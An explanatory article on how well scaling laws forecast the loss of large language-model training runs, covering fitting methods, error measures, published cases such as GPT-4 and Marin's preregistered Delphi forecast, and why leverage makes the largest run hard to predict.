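# Extrapolation error in scaling-law forecasts and why the largest model is often the hardest to predict

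## What a scaling law predicts and how its error is measured

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's performance from its number of parameters (adjustable weights), the amount of training data, or the total computation used in training. Researchers fit the formula to a series of cheap training runs, then extend the curve to a run they have not yet done, called the target run. Extrapolation error is the difference between the performance predicted for the target run and the performance measured when it finishes. Developers of large language models have relied on such forecasts since about 2020, and the run they most want to forecast is usually their most expensive to date.

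### Loss and training compute

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over text kept out of its training. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2.0 nats corresponds to a perplexity of e² ≈ 7.4, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

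Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token on the forward pass, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs about twice as much again. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. People disagree about which parameters belong in N, since the layer that turns tokens into numbers does almost no arithmetic while the attention layers do more of it on longer texts. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried six ways of counting and got a reasonable law from each.

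Developers forecast performance because training dozens of designs at full size would be too expensive. If parameters and data grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at 1 billion parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) describes how scaling laws help developers choose between designs. They train small versions of each candidate, extend the curves, and train at full size only the design with the lowest predicted loss. They can also use the curves to choose between a bigger model and more data.

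### The two standard formulas

The simpler formula has compute as its only input:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

E is the loss floor, the value that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. Even a very good model remains uncertain about the next token, because text is not fully predictable. Scaling can reduce only the excess loss, L − E, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives two conversions. Ten times as much compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−a), and halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. With a = 0.15, a tenfold increase in compute removes only 29% of the excess loss, and halving it takes about a hundredfold increase. The amplitude A sets the height of the curve. Its value depends on the units of C, so it means little alone.

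A power law that leaves out E, the loss floor, can forecast poorly. When *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) applied such a law to Pythia, a public family of language models of different sizes, the forecast loss for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.50 nats too low.

The second formula keeps parameters and data apart:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size and B/D^β is the loss due to its limited data, each with its own amplitude and exponent. (This A is a different number from the A above.) The formula is named after Chinchilla, the language model with which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularized it in 2022. Their exponents were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and their floor was about 1.7 nats.

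The two formulas agree if the developer splits each compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens. At the optimal split, shifting a little compute from one to the other doesn't reduce the loss, so the two excess terms stay in a fixed ratio and shrink together as the budget grows. The combined exponent is then a = αβ/(α + β). Chinchilla's values give 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 ≈ 0.15. A developer who uses a different split, for instance by training a small model on extra tokens so that it takes less compute to run, needs the two-variable formula.

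*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) stresses that a scaling law's fitted constants apply only to one architecture, one training distribution and one training recipe. The recipe is the set of rules for choosing the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and similar settings.

### How the constants are fitted

If the floor were known, fitting the compute formula would be ordinary school statistics. Subtract E from each measured loss and take logarithms:

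ln(L − E) = ln A − a·ln C

This is a straight line in ln C with slope −a. Least squares gives both constants directly by minimizing the sum of squared vertical distances between the data points and the line.

In practice the floor, E, is unknown, and no rearrangement then turns the formula into a straight line, so a computer has to search for the constants numerically. Bryant and Liu take the difference between the logarithms of predicted and observed loss for each run, score it with a Huber loss, and minimise the total with BFGS, an algorithm that adjusts the constants step by step to lower the total. The Huber loss grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a large one, so a single botched run has limited influence on the fitted curve. BFGS can stop at a minimum that is not the lowest, so Bryant and Liu restart it from many random points.

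Squared error is also common. Choshen and colleagues used it to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models, then repeated the analysis with a Huber loss and found the same trends, so the choice of penalty probably doesn't explain most bad forecasts. But if the largest run in the fit is off the curve because the curve has the wrong shape, the Huber loss reduces that run's influence just as it would for a faulty run, even though the largest run may be the best available evidence that the shape is wrong.

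It is worth examining a scaling law's errors as well as its fitted constants. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, advises checking whether the errors look like noise or follow a pattern, since a pattern suggests that the formula is missing something. It adds that an error in the loss floor can distort the exponents, which matters because small runs leave the floor uncertain.

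### Interpolation and extrapolation

A scaling curve can closely fit every run in a study and still mispredict the next larger one. A published error figure therefore measures forecasting accuracy only if it was computed on larger runs that the researchers left out of the fit.

Interpolation means predicting a run that has more compute than some of the runs used to fit the law and less than others. Random cross-validation is mostly interpolation. The analyst divides the runs at random into, say, five groups, fits the law to four of them, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been predicted. The fit nearly always includes runs with less compute than a held-out run and runs with more, and these constrain the curve near it. Bryant and Liu call the procedure a test of near-interpolation.

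The target run uses more compute than any run available to fit the scaling law. To test the law under the same conditions, researchers leave out the runs that used the most compute, fit the law to the rest, and predict the results of the runs they left out.

Bryant and Liu ran both tests on nine sets of training runs, five of them published language-model studies. The Chinchilla formula had a larger error on the top tenth by compute than under random cross-validation in eight of the nine. On Farseer, a large public set of runs with a single recipe, its typical error rose from 0.9% to 2.2%. The exception was a study in which models trained repeatedly on the same text, where the error fell from about 20% to 9%. (The comparison is a little rough, because the random folds held out twice as large a share of the runs.)

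The two tests can rank formulas in opposite orders, so choosing a formula by cross-validation can mean choosing the one that extrapolates worse. On the original Chinchilla runs, the Chinchilla formula had a cross-validation error of 1.7%, compared with 2.8% for Bryant and Liu's eight-constant extension of it. When the runs that used the most compute were held out instead, the Chinchilla formula's error was 2.3% and the extension's was 0.8%. One bad fold may explain the extension's higher cross-validation error, since its error varied from 0.5% to 9.0% between folds.

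An average over the held-out runs can also hide larger errors on some of them. *Skaling* (2026) also used the Farseer runs and kept its cross-validation separate from a test on 112 expensive runs. The Chinchilla formula's error was about 2.3% overall but 3.47% on the runs with a near-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

The distance a test extrapolates also matters. The extrapolation factor is the target run's compute divided by the largest compute in the fit. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports accurate predictions for three extra points at twice the compute of its largest fitted runs. This is a mild test because, with a floor of 1.7, a loss of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.15, doubling compute lowers the loss by only 0.03, so a forecast of no improvement would miss by about 1.5%. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models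 for particle physics, tested its predictions on five held-out runs at up to 113 times the largest fitted compute, and the worst prediction was off by 0.66%.

Even when a forecast is tested at the top of the range, an analyst whose runs have already finished can try several formulas and report the one that happened to predict the result accurately. Lourie and colleagues guard against this by fitting on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, making their choices on models of 67 to 134 million, and keeping the 268-million-parameter models for the final evaluation. A preregistered forecast prevents the problem entirely because it is published before the target run finishes.

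### Three ways to state the error

The most common measure is relative error, which is the difference between predicted and observed loss, divided by the observed loss. Choshen and colleagues average its absolute value over several checkpoints (saved states of the model) from the later part of the target run, to even out fluctuations. Taking the absolute value drops the sign, as they acknowledge, but a developer will care whether the run came out better or worse than forecast.

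The trouble with relative error is that the denominator includes the floor, which no amount of scaling removes. Dividing by the excess loss instead gives the error as a share of what training could still improve. A third measure, equivalent-compute error, converts the miss into the developer's own currency. It is the factor by which compute would have to change to turn the predicted loss into the observed one. Inverting the compute formula, as Zhao and Ren do, gives C = (A/(L − E))^(1/a), and the factor follows:

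equivalent-compute error = (observed excess loss / predicted excess loss)^(1/a)

Suppose a scaling law with a loss floor of 1.7 and a compute exponent of 0.15 forecasts a loss of 1.98, and the observed loss is 2.0. The error of 0.02 is 1% of the observed loss but 6.7% of the observed excess over the floor, which is 0.30. The predicted excess was 0.28, and (0.30/0.28)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.6, so the run only reached the loss that the curve predicts for about 1.6 times less compute. If the forecast had been 2.02, the run would have reached the loss that the curve predicts for about 1.5 times as much compute.

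A small percentage error in loss can therefore correspond to a large difference in compute, and that difference grows as models improve. At a loss of 3.0 on the same curve, a forecast 1% too low corresponds to a factor of less than 1.2 in compute, so comparing percentage errors between a small target run and a large one is misleading.

Choshen and colleagues put the best relative error typically obtained at 4%. They argue that this is accurate enough for choosing between designs, because they found no widely adopted modelling change that its proponents had justified with a smaller difference. They also point out that assuming the target will do no better than the best small model gives an average error of 18%. Both points are fair, but at a loss of 2.0 in the example, a 4% error corresponds to a factor of between five and eight in compute, depending on its direction, which is a lot for a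 developer deciding how much to spend on one very large run.

The second and third measures are sensitive to the fitted floor. If the floor is 1.8 instead of 1.7 and the exponent stays the same, the factor of 1.6 becomes 2.0. A careful report includes both the error in loss, which requires no assumption about the floor, and the converted figure with the constants used to calculate it.

### Four claims in "the largest model is the hardest to predict"

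People who say that the largest model is the hardest to predict may mean any of four things. Each claim has its own evidence, and some can be true in cases where others are not.

One reason the largest model is often the hardest to predict is that it lies furthest from the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent samples of small runs and found that the curves were similar near the data but diverged beyond it. Distance alone does not determine the error, however. Choshen and colleagues found that fitting on models closer in size to the target generally helps, but that the effect is neither strong nor consistent. Their forecast for a Pythia model 34 times larger than those in the fit was still reliable. The effect of distance was clear in OPT, another public model family. With part of the law taken from other models, the error for the 175-billion-parameter model was 37%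 when the fit included models up to 8.7 billion parameters and 15% when it included models up to 30 billion.

Once the largest run is included in the fit, it moves the curve more than a run in the middle does. Statisticians call this leverage, and for a straight-line fit it follows from arithmetic. An error in the largest fitted run therefore strongly affects the forecast for the next run, though high leverage does not show that the largest run was badly predicted.

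Developers often train the largest model with changed settings, and usually only once, so they have no repeat runs to show how much its loss depends on chance. Choshen and colleagues cite variation of up to 3.5% in loss between restarts of the same model. Even without a product to release, Lourie and colleagues searched 867 configurations at 4 million parameters and only 64 at 268 million. Size may partly make up for the smaller search, because large models may be easier to tune well than small ones if the recipe stays the same. In their experiments, the share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

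The remaining claim is about benchmark scores, such as the share of exam questions answered correctly, rather than loss. A score may stay near chance for several model sizes and then climb abruptly, even while loss falls smoothly. Lourie and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which as few as 39% of benchmark tasks scaled reliably. Abrupt change is far from universal, though. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted accuracy directly against compute, using only runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance. It predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error below three points.

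## How well fitted laws have predicted the loss of the largest run

Most of the evidence comes from laws fitted to models that had already finished training, but a few developers have forecast the loss before they knew it. The typical error in the after-the-fact tests is around 4% of the loss at best, while the most accurate advance forecast missed by no more than 0.2%. Part of that gap probably comes from the developers' tight control of their training recipes.

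### Published model families, predicted after the fact

Choshen and colleagues ran the broadest test. Their 485 models belong to more than 40 families, including GPT-3, Gopher, Pythia, OPT and Bloom. Models in a family share an architecture and training distribution, and differ only in their numbers of parameters and training tokens. For each family with at least three models, the researchers held out the largest size, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the others, and compared its forecast with the held-out loss.

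They conclude that nobody should expect or require a fit much better than their typical best error of 4%, because it is close to the 3.5% variation between restarts, but this now looks too pessimistic. The 3.5% is the top of the range that Sellam and colleagues reported in 2021 for BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has since made a forecast that was accurate to within a fraction of a percent, which would have needed luck as well as a good law if large models varied by 3.5% between restarts.

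The error also depended on which data Choshen and colleagues fitted. For OPT and Pythia, the forecasts missed by more than 15% when the fit included the first 10 billion tokens of each training run, and by 4–10% when it excluded them. Excluding them is reasonable because loss is erratic early in training. Fitting to intermediate checkpoints instead of only the last part of each run also helped. But Choshen and colleagues learned this from the same model families on which they report the error. Someone forecasting the largest OPT model in 2022 would not have known it, and might well have done worse.

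The distance of extrapolation explained surprisingly little of the error. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest with an error below 10%. In Pythia, the smallest models were not useful, but fits to different subsets of the rest gave similar forecasts. Choshen and colleagues also took the two constants for model size, A and α, from another study and fitted only the remaining constants to the new family. In the OLMo family, checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model then predicted a 7-billion-parameter model with an error below 1%. The same method produced the OPT forecast with a 15% error, more than 15 times the OLMo error, over a slightly shorter distance.

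Single odd runs seem to account for some of this. Adding a larger model to the fit shortens the extrapolation, but it sometimes made the forecast worse. Choshen and colleagues give Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model as an example. Cross-validation on the fitted models did not reveal the problem. Choshen and colleagues recommend training more models, with five as a safe number, rather than one big one. They could not combine the model families into a single curve of error against extrapolation distance because the families cover such different ranges.

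A developer can also shorten the extrapolation by starting the target run and forecasting from its early losses. Choshen and colleagues could generally estimate a model's final loss from about the first third of its training. This helps a developer decide whether to finish a run, but only after paying for about a third of it.

### GPT-4 and two fits that failed much sooner

OpenAI described the best-known loss forecast in its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023. It fitted the compute formula, including a loss floor, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI says it made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any of the run's partial results. The observed loss lies almost exactly on the published curve.

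An extrapolation factor of 10,000 is a severe test. With an exponent of 0.15, the excess loss falls by three-quarters over that distance, so a forecast of only a small improvement would have failed. Outsiders can't check much of the forecast because OpenAI published it together with the result, gave no figure for the error and did not release the fitted constants. They also can't convert the error into an equivalent amount of compute.

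Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, cites the GPT-4 forecast as a sign of what is possible but says the techniques and conditions behind it remain unclear. Xiao's own forecasts were much less accurate. Xiao trained two series of language models on the same web text. One used a standard design. The other used a wider network with a different activation function, four times the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) and normalized gradients. The second design did better in small runs.

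Xiao fitted the compute formula to five runs of each design, the largest at 40 exaflops (4 × 10¹⁹ operations). The formula has three constants, so five points give little chance of detecting a bad fit. The modified design diverged from its fitted curve at around 300 exaflops, less than 10 times the largest fitted compute, and the standard design did so at around 1,000 exaflops, less than 30 times.

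The forecasts were meant to guide the choice between the two designs, but they were badly wrong about where the standard design would overtake the modified one. The fitted curves cross between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops, whereas in the actual runs the standard design moved ahead between 200 and 300 exaflops. The predicted crossing was 13 to 25 times too high. A developer relying on the curves would choose the modified design for any run below the predicted crossing, including one of 1,000 exaflops, where the standard design was better.

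Very small errors in the curves are enough to cause this. Suppose that both designs have the same loss floor, that the modified design has 1% less excess loss at the top of the fitted range, and that its exponent is smaller by an amount d. The standard design catches up when compute has grown by a factor of about

e^(0.01/d)

With d = 0.005 the factor is about 7, and with d = 0.0021 it is about 117. Measured from 40 exaflops, these are roughly the actual and the predicted crossings in Xiao's experiment, and the two values of d differ by only 0.003. (The example is an illustration of the sensitivity; Xiao's fitted constants may have differed in other ways.)

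Xiao's experiment weakens the argument that a 4% error is good enough for choosing between designs. Choshen and colleagues suggest that their error figures may even be too cautious for that purpose, because the laws for two candidates can err in the same direction, so the errors partly cancel. The errors did not cancel in Xiao's experiment, where the two designs departed from their fitted curves at different points. A law with a 4% error will usually rank two candidates correctly if they differ by 20%, but it is little help when they differ by less than 1%.

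### Forecasts published in advance

In 2026 Marin released Delphi, a suite of language models with a scaling law fitted to the smaller ones. The suite starts at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Marin trained models of different sizes at each of several fixed compute budgets to find the best split between parameters and tokens. The target run used 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, to train a 25-billion-parameter model on about 628 billion tokens. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the model card for that run, the preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss while using 300 times less compute.

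On the example curve used earlier, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to an error in compute of about 9% at a loss of 2.0 and about 4% at a loss of 2.5. Delphi's own constants would change these numbers, but the error in compute is still far below the factor of five or more that a 4% error in loss can imply.

The training recipe probably helped as much as the fitted curve. Xiao had already shown that a training rule can seem harmless in small runs but hurt large ones. In one experiment, Xiao compared a fixed learning rate (the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights) with one that fell as the model became wider. The losses were nearly identical up to a width of 1,024. Beyond that, the fixed rate gave higher losses, and the gap kept growing with width.

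In another experiment, Xiao tested muP, a method for carrying the best settings from a small model over to larger ones, which many developers regard as good practice. Xiao combined it with constant weight decay, as the inventors of muP recommend, and compared it with a recipe that reduced both learning rate and weight decay as width grew. The muP recipe did better at small scale but worse at large scale. Constant weight decay had kept the weights too small throughout training. According to Xiao, the likely explanation is that muP assumes a fixed number of training tokens, whereas compute-optimal training gives larger models more tokens.

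Delphi's recipe deals with both difficulties. Marin multiplies the learning rate by

(T₀/T)^0.3

where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest model this factor is 0.19. For a model that Marin trained on 7 billion tokens, it is 0.74. If Marin had tuned the learning rate on the smaller model and left out the correction, the rate for the largest one would have been almost four times too high by its own rule.

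The other change was to drop weight decay. Marin trains with AdamH, a version of the common Adam optimizer that keeps the overall magnitude of each projection matrix (one of the large grids of weights that do most of the model's computation) at its starting value. Weight decay then has no effect on those matrices, and leaving it out removes one setting that could go wrong as models grow. The same rules and constants appear in Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the card for the model trained on 7 billion tokens. The target run was a larger member of the same series, which scaling laws assume but developers often can't guarantee.

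Marin's release also includes held-out models at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, with multiple random seeds, so outsiders can test the law on shorter extrapolations and estimate how much of the remaining error is due to chance. The result still covers only one architecture, one data mixture and, as Marin points out, a recipe meant for compute-optimal training.

Marin next forecast the loss of a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The model had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active for each token, and its training again used 10²³ FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) forecast a loss of 2.252. Surya Dantuluri, who reposted the announcement on a website of selected posts, wrote that Marin had beaten the forecast. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports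 that the result was within 1% of the forecast.

Together, these accounts place the final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25. On the example curve, a result at the lower end would match the forecast for about 1.3 times as much compute. A developer would be happy with a miss in that direction, but the forecast error could still have led it to buy more compute than it needed.

The new mixture-of-experts architecture mattered far more than the forecast error. Hall reports that it was in theory 6.7 times as fast to train as the dense Delphi recipe, which uses every parameter on every token, and 3.6 times as fast on the chips Marin used. The Delphi law was accurate for its own recipe, but it would have predicted a much higher loss than the mixture-of-experts model reached.

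In August 2026 Marin began training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula that is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 25 times the compute of either earlier target. Open Athena, the organization that hosts Marin, announced a public forecast of the model's loss on Paloma, a standard language-model benchmark, in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Hall wrote in early September that the run was matching Marin's predictions so far.

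Pretraining finished on 5 November. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks several changes on the loss curve, including an update to the data mixture, a second data phase and two increases in context length. The final loss is a clean test of the scaling law only if the forecast accounted for these changes.

### Whether the errors share a direction or grow with distance

If forecasts were consistently too optimistic, developers could correct for it. The published record gives no good reason to believe in such a bias, but it is also poor evidence against one, because so many errors are reported without a sign. Neither the average absolute errors that Choshen and colleagues report nor Marin's "within 0.2%" for Delphi can show a bias in either direction.

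Where the direction of the error is known, it varies between runs. Marin's mixture-of-experts run apparently had a lower loss than forecast. Xiao's modified design must have had a higher loss than forecast, because the standard design overtook it far earlier than predicted while still close to its own curve. The Pythia forecast in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* was also too low, but that law had no loss floor, so its forecasts would eventually have been too low for any model family.

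The largest run's loss could plausibly be higher or lower than forecast. It will be higher if the recipe's settings become less suitable as models grow, and lower if the developer finds improvements between the small runs and the large one. These errors may roughly balance across many developers, but they need not for a single developer with a single recipe. If nothing has changed, an error in one run is a reason to expect a similar error in the next.

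Across studies, the errors don't simply increase with extrapolation distance. Xiao's fits failed within a factor of 30. The particle-physics forecasts in *Predict before you train* stayed within 0.66% at up to 113 times the fitted compute, and Delphi was within 0.2% at about 300 times. The percentages from particle physics and language aren't strictly comparable, because the loss floor may make up a different share of the loss in each. Even so, it is hard to explain this ordering by distance. Recipe control is a better candidate, and the number and quality of the fitted runs may also matter.

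Long extrapolations can succeed because a forecast with a nearly correct exponent gets worse only slowly as compute grows. Suppose a fitted curve has the correct floor and passes exactly through the largest fitted run, but its exponent is wrong by 0.005. At x times that run's compute, the forecast excess loss is wrong by a factor of x^0.005. The error is 1.2% at 10 times the compute, 2.3% at 100 times and 4.7% at 10,000 times, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount.

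By the same reasoning, Delphi's 0.2% error would correspond to an exponent error of about 0.0014, if the final loss was near 2.25 and the floor was 1.7. Errors in the exponent and the floor could also have partly cancelled. A wrong floor matters more at long range, because the excess loss keeps shrinking while the error in the floor stays the same.

Within a single series of runs, predictions do seem to get worse as the extrapolation gets longer. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, which covers a later stage of training for the Delphi models, lets readers limit the compute of the runs used in the fit. Lowering the limit to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP removes the largest of the small runs and makes the predictions for held-out runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP worse. When the limit is lowered further, the fit collapses. Each reduction also leaves fewer runs to fit, so this does not isolate the effect of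 distance. In practice the two usually occur together, since a developer who can't afford a larger run for the fit has fewer runs and must extrapolate further.

### How selection may flatter the record

Every advance forecast of a large language model described here concerns one run, and a fairly inaccurate method can produce one accurate forecast. If a method's errors were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2%, about one forecast in twelve would still land within 0.2%. If a dozen developers used such a method and only the luckiest wrote about it, the published result would look just like Delphi's.

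The particle-physics study held out five runs, which are harder to predict accurately by chance than one. If the errors were independent, the same imaginary method would keep all five below 0.66% only about once in 900 attempts. The errors are not fully independent, because all five predictions come from one fitted curve and a lucky exponent improves them all, so the real chance is higher. With five runs, the particle-physics result is still stronger evidence of a low typical error than Delphi's single preregistered run, even though its worst error was larger. However, it concerns a different kind of model, so it is weak evidence about recipes for training on text.

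Marin published its forecasts where anyone could compare them with the result, so a bad miss would have been embarrassing. Readers of OpenAI's account of GPT-4 can't rule out selective reporting, because a company that makes private forecasts for many runs can describe only the one that worked, and readers can't tell how many others there were.

Researchers can select failures too. Xiao argued that results from small models can mislead, and two fits that went wrong illustrated this well. Xiao also calls the fitting procedure naive. Neither those two misses nor Delphi's result is good evidence of how accurate scaling laws normally are.

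Published model families are a biased sample, because developers rarely release a family whose largest run went badly and may retrain before publishing if they find a fault. The Pythia developers fixed inconsistencies in their code and, unusually, left two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model public. Choshen and colleagues note that the two differ in loss by 40%. If the developers had released only the corrected version, the family would have looked more predictable than its training actually was.

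A forecast can also influence the run that is supposed to test it. If the loss rises above the predicted curve, engineers will look for a fault and may restart from an earlier checkpoint or change a setting. This is one of the best uses of a forecast, but it means that close agreement at the end is partly the result of these repairs. A developer planning the next run should ask how many there were.

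## How the highest-compute runs steer the forecast

In a straight-line fit, the largest run's leverage depends only on how much compute each run uses, so a developer can calculate it before training anything. High leverage pulls the line toward the largest run, so a line that passes close to that run may still predict the next one badly.

### The weight of each run

Lourie and colleagues take logarithms to turn a power law into a straight line. Here u is the logarithm of the scale (compute, parameters or data) and y is the logarithm of the loss. If the loss floor is known, y can be the logarithm of the excess loss instead. If the floor is unknown, the results are only approximate.

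Suppose the developer has one measured loss at each of K scales, and write u_j and y_j for the values at scale j. Let ū and ȳ be their averages, and let S_uu = Σ(u_j − ū)², which measures how widely the runs are spread. Least squares gives a slope of Σ(u_j − ū)·y_j / S_uu and a line through the point (ū, ȳ). The forecast at a target scale u* is ȳ plus the slope times (u* − ū), which rearranges to

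ŷ(u*) = Σ h_j·y_j, with h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S_uu

The forecast is a weighted sum of the measured log-losses, and the weight h_j is the leverage of run j. The term 1/K is the same for every run, because an error in any run shifts the whole line up or down a little. The other term describes how the run tilts the line, and it grows with both the run's and the target's distance from the centre of the data. The weights always add up to 1 and do not depend on the measured losses.

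Take four runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP. If each tenfold step counts as one unit, the scales are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the centre ū is 2.5 and S_uu is 5. The weights for targets one and two steps beyond the data are:

| Run in the fit | Weight for a 10²² target | Weight for a 10²³ target |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0 | −0.1 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.0 | 1.3 |

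If the loss of the top run is 1% too high, the forecast rises by 1% at 10²² FLOP and by 1.3% at 10²³. The same error in the 10¹⁹ run has no effect on the forecast at 10²² and lowers the one at 10²³ by 0.1%. In the smallest run, it makes the line steeper, which lowers the two forecasts by 0.5% and 0.8%.

When y is the logarithm of the excess loss, these are percentages of the excess loss. On the example curve with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15, suppose the top run's loss is 1% higher than the 2.2 it should have been, an error of 4.4% of its excess loss. The resulting forecast error, measured in compute, grows from a factor of 1.33 at one step to 1.45 at two, even though it falls from about 0.8% to 0.7% as a percentage of the loss.

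The largest run influences the forecast even more when there are fewer scales to fit. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs by fitting on models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checking the predictions against models with 134 million. If the fit were a straight line, the prediction would give the 34-million-parameter result a weight of about 1.67 and the 4-million-parameter result a weight of −0.67.

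### How uncertain the forecast is

If the errors in the measured log-losses are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, the variance of the forecast is

Var(ŷ) = σ²·Σh_j² = σ²·[1/K + (u* − ū)²/S_uu]

In the four-run example, the forecast's standard deviation is 1.22σ one step beyond the data and 1.64σ two steps beyond. The top run contributes two-thirds of the variance at one step.

This formula covers only the uncertainty in the line. The target run has its own random error, so the variance of the difference between forecast and result is larger:

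Var(y* − ŷ) = σ²·[1 + 1/K + (u* − ū)²/S_uu]

The typical miss is then 1.58σ at one step, 1.92σ at two, and 2.70σ at four, which is an extrapolation factor of 10,000. Random error by itself therefore makes a four-step forecast less than twice as bad as a one-step forecast. This fits the finding that distance explains surprisingly little of the published errors, but the calculation assumes that the straight line is correct. Zhao and Ren illustrate the same widening with simulated runs and a known floor, and note that estimating the floor adds uncertainty.

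### Why a close fit to the largest run is weak evidence

A run also has leverage on its own fitted value. For run j this is

h_jj = 1/K + (u_j − ū)²/S_uu

In the example, leverage is 0.7 for the smallest and largest runs and 0.3 for the two in between. The largest run's own result therefore has a weight of 0.7 in its fitted value, which is part of the reason the line passes close to that run's result.

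The size of the effect follows from two standard results. If a run is included in the fit, its residual has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − h_jj). If the analyst leaves the run out and predicts it from the others, the prediction error has a standard deviation of σ/√(1 − h_jj). These standard deviations are 0.55σ and 1.83σ for the largest run, compared with 0.84σ and 1.20σ for an inner run.

In the four-point fit, the end runs usually lie closer to the line than the inner runs, even though they are harder to predict. Dividing a run's residual by 1 − h_jj gives the prediction error for that run when the line is fitted without it. For the largest run, this multiplies the residual by 3.3, so if the run lies 0.5% from the line, a line fitted to the other three would have missed it by 1.7%.

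Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that most did not report validating the law in any meaningful way. Papers that gave their number of data points used between four and several hundred, but most used fewer than 50. Most of the papers that did validate their law tested it on larger models than those used to fit it.

A close fit to all the runs does not make the forecast much more reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard Chinchilla procedure to four published sets of runs, starting the search from 3,125 points. They looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well and compared forecasts up to 300 times the largest training compute. Among these fits, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another.

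Some of that disagreement comes from poor optimization, since the standard fits had penalties between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. Better optimization would not remove all of it. On simulated data, two fits within 1% of the lowest penalty still disagreed about the required compute by a factor of about 75. These laws have five constants, including an unknown floor, so their fits can disagree much more than straight-line fits can.

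### The smallest run is just as hard to predict

Leverage makes runs at either end of the compute range influential and hard to predict, so any special difficulty with the largest must come from something else. The formulas are symmetric, so with equal noise, a fit that leaves out the smallest of the four runs misses it by 1.83σ, the same as for the largest. Similarly, a forecast for 10¹⁷ FLOP would give the 10¹⁸ run a weight of 1 and the 10²¹ run a weight of −0.5.

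The largest model is often the hardest to predict partly because developers only forecast runs larger than those they have finished. It is easier to do a smaller run than to predict it. Researchers can also discard small runs that don't fit. Li and colleagues mention several studies that dropped their smallest models or earliest checkpoints. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which used simulated data, fitted only the five largest of its eight model sizes because small models often deviate from a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) dropped the five highest losses from the Chinchilla data because they apparently came from poor optimization. If published curves look worse at the top than at the bottom, one possible reason is that researchers can drop small runs but developers cannot drop the target run.

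Dropping small runs makes the forecast noisier. In the four-run example, leaving out the smallest raises the weight of the largest in the next forecast from 1 to 1.33, and the forecast's standard deviation from 1.22σ to 1.53σ. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refitted 245 Chinchilla runs without those trained on the least data. The error increased if the refit kept runs that had not yet reached the power law or removed so many that good data was lost.

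Noise may also differ between the smallest and largest runs, though the evidence is mixed. Small models are harder to tune. Lourie and colleagues calculate how far the best of M random configurations falls short of the best achievable loss, ignoring random variation between identical runs. The shortfall shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly the number of independent ways the settings affect the loss. After 16 tries, the expected shortfall is 5.9% of the range of losses near the optimum if γ is 2, but only 0.7% if γ is 1. In their experiments, γ fell towards 1 as models grew, so with equal tuning effort the smallest run would probably have a larger error than the largest.

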